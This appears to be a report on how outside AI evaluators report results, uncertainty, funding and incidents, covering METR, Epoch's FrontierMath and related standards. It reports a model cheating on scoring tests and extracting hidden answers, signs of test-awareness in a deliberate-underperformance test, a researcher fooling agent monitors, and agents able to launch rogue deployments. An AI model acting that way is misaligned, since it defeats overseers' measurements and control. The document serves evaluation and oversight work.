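The International Network, a group of government bodies, published the *Best Practice* guidance in July 2026 for outside evaluators that run automated tests. The guidance builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Canada's institute wrote the list that ISED published, and intended it for every kind of evaluator. The playbook of May 2026 was written by a developer whose models these evaluators test.

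| What to report | STREAM | International Network | ISED | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ability and threat model | Objective and exact definition of what the test measures | Purpose and context of use | Which of three kinds of claim the test supports |
| Model | Version, safeguards and differences from the released model | Version, provider and safeguards | Version and settings | Version, reasoning setting and safeguards |
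| Harness | Tools and harness | Settings only; tests of agents are out of scope | Details of the system, if it is complex | Full description |
| Budget | Limits on time and tokens, for full credit | Reasoning effort and number of attempts | No separate item | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Elicitation | Methods, in detail for full credit | Every change tried, with its effect | Prompts | Methods and how well they fit the claim |
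| Scoring checks | Graders, their agreement and quality control | Human checks on automatic grading; cheating | Human checks on automatic grading | Cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate failure |
| Uncertainty | Interval and number of runs | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals in almost all cases | No item |
| Conflicts of interest | No separate item | No item | Yes | No item |
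| Withheld material | Statement by an independent party that has seen it | No item | Description of sensitive data | Exemption for security and confidentiality |

Only the Canadian list has an item for conflicts of interest. STREAM comes close by requiring reports to describe the developer's part in building a test and the graders' affiliations. But an evaluator could fully comply with the other three documents without disclosing that the developer had paid it. The omission from the playbook is particularly awkward because OpenAI pays its outside assessors or gives them free use of its models.

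OpenAI's list also has no item for confidence intervals. OpenAI does ask evaluators to explain how confirmed cheating affected the score, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't show. Readers need both, because how evaluators treat cheating can affect the score far more than chance does.

OpenAI gives the most thorough advice on harnesses. It asks evaluators to run its models at least once through its own Codex harness, so that a crude setup doesn't hide an ability. This is a reasonable minimum, but evaluators have good reason to try other harnesses too, because in METR's 2025 trial Codex produced a much shorter time horizon than METR's own harness.

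The International Network's guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. STREAM has five criteria for interpretation. A report must connect its conclusion to the evidence, state what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and include a prediction of how the model might improve over the next few months. It must also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. These are good requirements for a safety test, because a score of 60% means little if readers don't know which score would have been alarming.

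The documents also differ on secrecy. Under STREAM, developers can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish its statement about them. OpenAI's list only makes its requirements subject to security and confidentiality, so an evaluator could meet it while omitting something important without saying so. STREAM's rule is better, but it requires an outside body with time to review the details. None of the four documents has an item for access that an evaluator requested and the developer refused.

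Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the reports came out before it did, but the researchers invited the companies to dispute their grades. Every report fell short on the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, and none stated what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

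Details like these can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, but it had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used their recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the others.

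McCaslin and colleagues point out that an evaluation report could meet their reporting standard even if the evaluation was highly flawed, as long as the report gave readers enough information to notice the flaws.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example of how to report a measurement that didn't work. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the models' raw reasoning and a guide to using Codex. METR then ran its usual software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

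The three time horizons that METR got by counting these runs in different ways look even less certain next to their confidence intervals:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

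The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so it's easy to see why METR considered none of the estimates robust.

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting cheating as success probably overestimates it. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If METR failed to detect some of the cheating, even the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

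METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research, and that it wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR was right to state this basis, because it is weaker evidence than a successful measurement. OpenAI supplied the scores, and a past trend can't show whether a new model has suddenly departed from it.

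METR mostly tested what the model could do, not whether it was trustworthy. METR found the model's visible cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what result would show that a model was trustworthy. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't show this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

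METR was equally specific about its independence. It said OpenAI had to approve the post, but had informally agreed to check only for confidential information. METR also said the review hadn't changed the post's conclusions or tone. Readers can't confirm this, but they know that OpenAI's legal power over the post went further than the informal agreement.

### The limits of METR's tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol would have been hard to measure even if it had never cheated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that limit, and the confidence interval for the third extends well past it.

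METR still had few long tasks, even after it enlarged its collection in January. A very capable model therefore fails too few tasks for METR to tell clearly where the model's limit lies.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them could lower the 50% time horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. (This is separate from the modelling mistake that METR corrected the same month.) A published horizon of 10 hours might therefore be 7 hours after correction, or even 4.

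Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software and research, so a model with a 10-hour horizon for software would have one of 6 to 15 minutes for those tasks. METR also advises readers not to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

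Even for software, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people who set the task lengths were skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. This policy could leave out models that are too capable for METR's tasks or that cheat too much. By early September 2026, METR hadn't added GPT-5.6 Sol to its time horizon chart. METR's separate post on the failed measurement was especially valuable because readers could otherwise have learned nothing from the model's absence.

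### What 83 correct answers out of 100 show

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 83% score is exact for those questions, but readers usually want to know how the model would do on similar ones, and the 100 are only a sample of those.

ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for this example. The Wilson method, which works well for scores near 0% or 100%, produces the same figures. If *p* is the observed share of correct answers, *n* the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

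[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.83 and *n* = 100, this is (0.849 ± 0.076) / 1.038, or 74% to 89%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 76% to 90%.

If another model answers 87 questions correctly, its interval is 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't prove the models are equally good. The interval for the 4-point difference is more informative, running from about −6 to 14 points if the scores are independent, so the evaluator can't tell which model is better.

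These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 100 questions cover 20 laboratory experiments, with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands an experiment may get all five wrong. If answers about the same experiment have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions provide only as much information as about 33 independent ones, because 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33. The interval widens to about 67% to 92%. A report should therefore state how the questions are related as well as how many there are.

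### What zero successes out of 30 show

Safety evaluators often have to interpret a result of zero. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a dangerous task. The highest success rate *p* that this result still allows is the one at which 30 independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time, as in the earlier check of sample tasks for faults:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

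The evaluator can say with one-sided 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 9.5%. (A two-sided 95% interval would extend to 11.6%, so the report should say which kind it uses.)

A 9.5% success rate could be very dangerous, because an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.905²⁰ ≈ 0.86). At $50 per attempt, each success would cost about $530 on average. This is why OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

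To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, the evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success. This may be practical for a short quiz but not for a simulated attack that takes a day and uses 100 million tokens. When more attempts are impractical, the evaluator should publish the limit that its completed attempts support.

The limit rises further if the evaluator relies on a monitor that misses some dangerous behaviour. METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. If a monitor with that detection rate finds no dangerous behaviour in 30 runs, the limit is about 12% (9.5 / 0.79) rather than 9.5%.

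### Rewriting "no dangerous capability found"

In an invented example, an evaluator gives an agent 30 attempts to break into a simulated office network, and it never succeeds. The evaluator could write "no dangerous cyber capability found". This is literally true, but many readers will take it to mean that the model has no such capability. A claim that the data support would be longer:

> Version 3 of the model, with its refusals removed, failed in all 30 attempts to break into a simulated office network without human help. Each attempt had a budget of 20 million tokens. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate on this network, with this harness and budget, is no higher than about 9.5% (one-sided 95% confidence). In 11 attempts the model was still making progress when the budget ran out, so it might have succeeded with a larger budget. Two engineers spent a week on elicitation,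 but the developer didn't allow them to train the model further. The test didn't cover other networks or attacks by a person working with the model. The developer provided free use of the model and removed nothing from the text.

For a headline, the evaluator could write, "The model failed all 30 attempts at a simulated attack, but it might succeed with a larger budget." This is short enough for a news story and much harder to misread.

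To claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs an argument about the test's difficulty. A model that fails a test much easier than the real harmful task probably can't do the task either. Failing a test that is as hard as the task or harder is much weaker evidence, since the model may still be able to do easier versions of the task. McCaslin and colleagues use this reasoning for what they call "rule out" thresholds. In their invented example, novices score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test about laboratory problems, so a model that scores below 60% is unlikely to have expert-level skill in a real laboratory.

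A score just below a threshold doesn't show that a model's true score is below it. If the threshold is 60% and a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval is about 45% to 64%, so its true score could be above 60%. The whole interval would fall below 60% only if the model answered 50 or fewer correctly. Before the test, an evaluator should choose the threshold and say whether the score or the top of the interval has to fall below it. Otherwise it could pick whichever rule suits its conclusion after seeing the result.

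### Boilerplate and useful caveats

Most reports contain caveats such as "results may not generalise" or "no evaluation is perfect". These are true of every evaluation, so they don't help readers judge a particular one. A useful caveat describes a specific problem and, if possible, includes its size and whether it raises or lowers the result.

| Boilerplate | Useful caveat |
|---|---|
| Results may not apply to other settings. | On computer tasks that depend on vision, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. |
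| Elicitation may have been incomplete. | Scores were still rising at the highest budget, so the result is a lower bound. |
| Automated monitoring has limitations. | The monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. |
| The developer reviewed the text. | The developer could legally block conclusions that relied on private information. |

OpenAI describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would fail a test on purpose. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead people to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these runs, and none of the comparison runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. OpenAI reported this alongside the good result, which gave readers a specific reason to be cautious about it. Even without such signs, the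 result wouldn't have been conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the International Network warns.

Too many caveats can be almost as unhelpful as none, because readers can't tell which ones matter. An evaluator should put caveats that could change the conclusion next to the main result and the rest in an appendix. It can drop a caveat when better evidence removes the problem. METR told its supporters that deeper access for its Frontier Risk Report had let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed, but the same project introduced a new caveat about METR's working relationships with the companies.

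### Whether candour helps developers and attackers

An evaluator might hesitate to publish its limits because a developer could use them to dismiss a finding it dislikes. This is a real risk, particularly if the developer has a large press office and the evaluator has none. But many limits make an alarming result more convincing. If a model wrote a working cyberattack when the evaluator had only three days, a small budget and poor elicitation, a better test would probably have found more, so the developer can't reasonably cite the short test as a reason to worry less.

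Other limits do weaken an alarming result. The model might have seen the answers in training, the scoring might have been too generous, or an expert might have given the model more help than a real attacker would. An evaluator should say whether each limit probably makes the result overstate or understate the risk, so that a developer can't use a limit that understates the risk to play down the result. If a finding is weak, the developer is right to object, and people will more readily believe the evaluator's next report if it has already acknowledged the weakness.

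The coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol gives some evidence that admitting a failed measurement doesn't keep a finding out of the news. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* both put the cheating in their headlines, so METR's failed measurement became news about the model rather than an excuse for OpenAI. But Transformer also used the 11.3-hour estimate to rank the model against two of Anthropic's, although it later quoted METR's statement that the number wasn't robust. An evaluator that publishes an unreliable number should expect people to compare it with other models' numbers. It can make this less likely by giving the full range in the first sentence and leaving the number off its charts.

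Attackers are a more serious concern, but knowing about most limits is of little use to them. If a report says that the evaluator didn't test for persuasion or had no virologist, a criminal learns nothing about how to misuse the model, and anyone with access to the model can already try. A precise description of what a monitor misses is much more dangerous, because an attacker or a future model could use it to avoid detection.

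The evaluator can usually publish the size of such a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR reported this in its progress report and added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Readers learn that the monitoring has a serious weakness and that current models would find it very hard to exploit, but they don't learn the method. An evaluator can likewise publish the share of cases its own monitors miss and give the examples only to the developer and other evaluators.

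## Funding applications and reports to donors

Evaluators also have to describe their limits to funders, often before they have any results. In a funding application, an evaluator describes a test it hasn't built, the harm it wants to measure, specialists it may still need to hire and access that no developer has granted yet. It could leave most of this out of a public report, but a funder needs it to judge whether the project can work.

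Evaluators benefit from sounding confident in funding applications. They compete for the same money, and funders can't easily check their forecasts, so an evaluator that admits its method may fail can lose to one that has a worse method but sounds more certain. The winner then has a reason to sound just as confident when it reports to the donor.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, called for proposals for better capability evaluations. It expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million. New tests had to be hard enough that strong results would provide "unambiguous evidence of serious risks". This requirement is sensible, but applicants can't promise to meet it before they build the test.

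Open Philanthropy asked applicants to start with a short form and spend no more than an hour on it. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and some then discussed their plans and budget with a member of staff. Open Philanthropy didn't plan to give feedback on most of the short forms, so an applicant that admitted a weakness and was turned down at that stage usually couldn't tell whether the admission had counted against it.

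### Who reads an application

Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might consult outside advisers. It didn't promise confidentiality in its description of the application process, so applicants would have had to ask about it before sharing anything sensitive.

The field is so small that a funder's adviser may well be an applicant's competitor. Open Philanthropy thanked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Geoffrey Irving of AISI, among others, for comments on the draft call. Consulting them is not improper, since they know what a good test needs, but an applicant that explains a new method in detail may be explaining it to a rival. Readers also change jobs. The call thanks Ajeya Cotra as an Open Philanthropy colleague, and METR now lists her among its technical staff.

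Some applications are public from the start, such as those on Manifund, a website where organisations and individual researchers post proposals and anyone can ask questions or donate. On Manifund's *Apollo Research* page, Apollo told possible donors that it would probably have 15 to 30 staff by the following June if it had the funds. This is a good way to make a forecast because it gives a range and states the condition.

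Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, another Manifund proposal, is less careful. It tells donors that the chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, "wrote" the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and "designed" MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The first has six authors and the second has seven, so "co-wrote" would have been more accurate and just as impressive. Fundraisers often write like this, but precision matters more for an organisation that checks other people's claims.

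A public proposal lets outsiders correct its claims, but it is unsuitable for describing a sensitive method. One small grant programme on Manifund, run by the head of Apollo Research, let applicants choose between a public page and a separate form. It offered $1,000 to $10,000 for work on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people in charge of it.

When the funder is a government, the public may be able to obtain the application. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department, so the Act applies to submissions to schemes such as AISI's now-closed Request for Evaluations and Agent Scaffolding, and to anything METR sends AISI as a grantee. Officials can withhold information given to them in confidence, or information whose release would harm commercial interests or national security. But marking every page "confidential" doesn't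 guarantee that they will withhold it, and for commercial interests they must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. The Act doesn't cover private foundations or, unusually for a public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British funder of AI safety research.

American law may protect a nonprofit's plans less well than a company's. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. But in *Washington Research Project v. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* (1974), a federal appeals court held that a noncommercial scientist's research design was neither. Before sending a sensitive method to an American agency, an evaluator should ask which exemption would cover it. The evaluator can also put sensitive details in a separate annex, which makes them easier for the agency to withhold if someone requests the file.

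### What to write in each field

Most application forms ask for roughly the same things:

| Field | State in writing | Keep general | Discuss orally or leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Who did what in past work; missing skills | Likely hires who haven't told their employers | Their names |
| Threat model | Who could do harm, which ability they lack and why the test measures it | Steps of a biological attack or cyberattack | Any step that isn't public |
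| Method | What the evaluator has tried, what failed and what would show that the method doesn't work | Techniques for defeating safeguards | Test questions and answers |
| Access | Agreements that the developer lets it mention; the plan if access fails | The kind of access it needs | Unreleased models |
| Security | Controls and outside audits | Known gaps | How to exploit a gap |
| Money | Other funders, free model use and shareholdings | Donors who want to be anonymous | Their names, if they agree |
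| Publication | Who can delay, redact or veto the results | Reasons for withholding material | The withheld material |

A conversation leaves fewer copies than a form, but the funder may take notes, and a developer's confidentiality terms normally cover speech as well as writing. Conversation is suitable only for information that the evaluator is free to share but would rather not have forwarded. The evaluator should put serious weaknesses in writing, because the people who make the final decision may not have been in the meeting.

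Open Philanthropy listed several abilities it wanted to test, including AI research, cyberattacks and undermining human oversight. It would consider another ability only if the applicant had a specific threat model showing that a catastrophe required it. For cyberattacks, it wanted tests that covered every stage of an attack and related the scores to what particular kinds of attacker can do. An applicant can meet this requirement without writing instructions for an attack. For example, it might say that criminal groups can already exploit known software flaws but rarely find new ones, and that the test measures whether a model can find them. The applicant can leave out more specific details until it knows who will read them.

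An evaluator should tell the funder how likely it thinks a project is to succeed. Suppose it seeks funding for a new test and thinks there is a 60% chance that the method will work and a 50% chance that a developer will grant the necessary access. If these are independent, the project has only a 30% chance of success. A funder could not learn this from an application that just called both steps "realistic".

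The evaluator could instead ask for $200,000 to try the method on public models and negotiate access, with the other $800,000 to follow only if both succeed. The funder's expected spending would fall from $1 million to

$200,000 + 0.3 × $800,000 = $440,000.

That is about $1.5 million per successful project instead of $3.3 million. Admitting the uncertainty makes this cheaper plan possible.

Applicants are tempted to describe friendly conversations with a developer as an access agreement. METR once handled this well on its website, in a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR said it thought evaluators needed formal access commitments and that it didn't yet have any.

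When a funder asks which developers have agreed to give access, an evaluator with secret access must also avoid an answer that lets the funder infer it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) mentions standard responses that staff can give to sensitive questions, and an evaluator could write one for funders, such as "We never discuss non-public access in applications." The funder can still protect itself by making a later payment depend on access.

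Developers and funders want to know that an evaluator can keep secrets, and an outside audit is more convincing than the evaluator's own assurance. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor examines whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II audit also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. An application should say which type the evaluator has, since many readers won't know the difference.

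A gap in ability is easiest to admit when the grant would help close it. An evaluator without a virologist can say so and ask for funding to hire one. If it doesn't plan to hire one, it should limit its claims to what its current team can test.

### METR's two accounts of the Frontier Risk Report

Once a project has funding, the evaluator has to tell its donors how the work went. METR publishes these reports, so anyone can compare them with what it told the public elsewhere.

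METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) was also an appeal for funding. METR wrote that it aimed to produce the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessments of the near-term risk of losing control of AI. This was one of three lines of work, and METR said it could make excellent use of about $5 million for each in 2026.

The resulting Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered the four companies that took part. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet make one that would survive a serious effort to stop it, but METR expected this kind of lasting deployment to become more plausible within months.

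METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which went to supporters the following month, gives the same conclusions as the risk report, including the warning about the coming months. But it describes the project as the most rigorous of its kind and free of the caveats that earlier projects needed. Only the risk report calls the project a pilot, and it adds that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The progress report also omits the companies' right to leave silently, their redactions and METR's reluctance to make some unflattering claims, all of which the risk report mentions.

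The two accounts are compatible. The progress report is about how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and METR had much better evidence than in its earlier tests of single models. The risk report's warning is about whether the process could hold a company to account. An assessment can be the most rigorous of the few done so far and still let a company walk away.

However, a donor who read only the progress report would get too favourable an impression. They could easily misread "without the caveats needed by previous projects" as "without important caveats", and the risk report contains several. METR did link to the full report on the first page, and its donation page, *Why donate?*, calls the project a pilot assessment. METR wasn't hiding anything, but the progress report left out facts that a donor would want when deciding whether to pay for a second round. One more sentence would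 have been enough: "Companies could leave without the public knowing and could remove private information, so this work can't replace binding oversight."

METR has been much more candid with donors about its research methods. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR described a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, and warned that this was a snapshot of one setting. Two reports later, in *Progress Report December* (2026), it told donors that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some programmers had refused to take part, or had kept certain tasks out of the follow-up study, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw data probably understated the benefit. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

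The same report said that METR's newly enlarged set of tasks was already nearly too easy for the best models, and that it was unclear whether realistic simulations could solve the problem of models recognising tests. These admissions are serious, but they are easier to make to a donor than one about working relationships, because a donation can pay for longer tasks but can't make METR less dependent on developers for access.

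### Who paid for FrontierMath

Donors who receive reports already know about their own funding, but many of the people who worked on FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI had funded it.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models, created the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the funding terms. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI owned these problems and could see them along with their solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

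Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to make its involvement public. Epoch asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but made the announcement before OpenAI had agreed. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model and reported a score of 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

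The matter became controversial in January 2025, when a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email the problems or put them in online editing tools. Many didn't know about OpenAI's funding, and nobody told them in December either. The writer believed most of them expected Epoch to keep the questions fully private and run every test itself. If so, they were carefully guarding the problems against leaks without knowing that OpenAI already had most of them.

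Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this had been a mistake and that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable condition. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch's later statement, however, says the agreement never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was allowed to say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not systematically.

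The two accounts also differ on the held-out set. Besiroglu wrote of a set that OpenAI hadn't seen, which sounded as if it already existed. Epoch's lead mathematician said around the same time that Epoch was still developing it, and according to the later statement, Epoch was finalising 50 problems. OpenAI would receive those questions but not the solutions. Withholding only the solutions is still useful protection, but weaker than using a set OpenAI had never seen.

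These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician personally thought the score was legitimate, although Epoch hadn't yet verified it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had promised verbally not to use the material for training. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders might have no way to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

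Some forum readers pointed out that a company that promises not to train on the problems can still use the questions and answers to test many experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. Others were less worried, because OpenAI already had plenty of difficult problems and FrontierMath gave the public useful information about AI progress. That is a reasonable defence of the benchmark, but the mathematicians still needed to know about OpenAI's access before deciding whether to contribute.

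Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public proactively. Its *Our funding* page now lists several projects with OpenAI, including the original benchmark and a 2026 audit of its data. The page gives the sums for most large donations but none for company contracts, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI. Epoch also discloses there that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, but not how much. The amount matters because Epoch publishes influential measurements of AI progress and could benefit when share prices rise.

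Disclosure also lets other people pass the information on. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, notes beside its FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that the benchmark tests OpenAI's models. In its call, Open Philanthropy cited o3's 25% score and noted in a footnote that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark.

Epoch's best chance to avoid these problems came before it announced the benchmark. OpenAI presumably wanted the benchmark to become well known, so Epoch could have refused to announce it until OpenAI agreed to be named as the funder. Other evaluators can reserve the right in their contracts to tell contributors, before they start, who is paying and who will see their work.

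### What different funders encourage

Every source of money gives an evaluator some reason to shade the truth:

| Source | Temptation to overstate | Temptation to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Importance, originality and the size of the danger | Slow progress and dependence on developers |
| Developers | Thoroughness of a reassuring test | Unwelcome findings and the developer's access to the test |
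| Investors | Demand for testing and how easily it can grow | Work that needs scarce experts; lost customers |
| Governments | Usefulness to current policy | Results that embarrass the government |
| Pooled fund | Fit with the fund's approved methods | Doubts about those methods |

Donations protect evaluators from commercial pressure, but a foundation that worries about catastrophe may be more willing to renew a grant if the last test found something alarming. This is the opposite of the bias that developers' money creates, and critics of AI safety research are right to ask about it. Evaluators can reduce it by telling donors in advance that they will publish reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones.

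A single donor can also supply most of an evaluator's donations. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million in donations since 2022 for which Epoch AI's page states sums. These figures exclude small donations and all company contracts. Still, an evaluator in this position would find it hard to publish harsh criticism of the donor or of another project the donor funds. METR lists many more supporters, including AISI, but its main page doesn't give the amounts, so readers can't tell how evenly the money is spread.

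In a contract with a developer, the terms on payment and publication matter a great deal, and FrontierMath shows that the developer's access to the test matters too. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partner. That is worth considering, but Epoch already had the right to publish its FrontierMath results, and this didn't prevent the problem.

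Investors expect an evaluator such as Irregular to grow, and much of that growth may have to come from the developers it tests. A company that raises money by describing its tests as fast and repeatable will find it harder to tell a customer that a test needs another month. Government money avoids this pressure, but ministers may want results that suit their policy. A government institute that funds evaluators and also runs its own tests may favour methods like its own.

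*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund to break the link between developer and evaluator. Each leading AI company would pay in perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time. The largest contribution would have been more than three times the roughly $15 million that METR was seeking for its three lines of work in 2026.

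The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. The proposal cites the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set minimum standards for evaluators and approve their methods. Evaluators that worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

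This would clearly improve on direct payment, because a developer couldn't use fees to reward or punish an evaluator. But the money would still come mostly from the companies, and under the proposal their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would start the fund. Rotation would be difficult while so few evaluators can test the most advanced models. A single large fund could also make applications more alike, since an evaluator with an unusual method might have nowhere else to apply. The fund could reserve some money for methods it hasn't approved, and ask every applicant what result would show that its idea had failed.

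A pooled fund also wouldn't give evaluators access to models. A company could pay its full share and then refuse to let a critical evaluator test its next model. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have a protected way to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. To be effective, those penalties would also have to cover refusing access.

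## Reporting the evaluator's own errors and incidents

An evaluator that describes its successes to donors also has to report its mistakes. These include incidents, in which a test harms or nearly harms someone outside it, and measurement errors, which make a published result wrong. Evaluators had serious cases of both in 2026, and some reported them much better than others.

### The order of decisions

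After an incident, an evaluator should take seven steps, roughly in this order:

1. Contain it. Stop every run that shares the faulty setup, and keep the logs and machines for the investigation.
2. Notify the people affected, with enough detail for them to check their own systems.
3. Tell the developers whose models took part, and any others whose models went through the same setup.
4. Set the scope of the review: which runs, over what period, and who checks the work.
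5. Publish what happened.
6. Correct the account openly, with dates, when new facts emerge.
7. Follow up by reporting whether the promised fixes and reviews took place.

An evaluator should warn the people affected by an incident before it warns the developer, because those people may be losing data without knowing it. Its agreement with the developer should therefore let it warn outsiders without asking permission. Participants in a NIST workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

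The review depends on records the evaluator made before anything went wrong. A commentary in SC Media, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, suggests that clients ask whether an evaluator could tell them, months later, which of their runs used a faulty configuration. An evaluator that can't may have to warn every client and recheck everything.

In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices include preserving evidence, checking that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent, and telling the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

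The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight. Their examples include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. An incident can therefore still count even if the evaluator's own configuration error made it possible. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive objected that the guidance addresses the organisations running the agents and neglects the outsiders whose systems those agents reach.

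### AISI's cyber test

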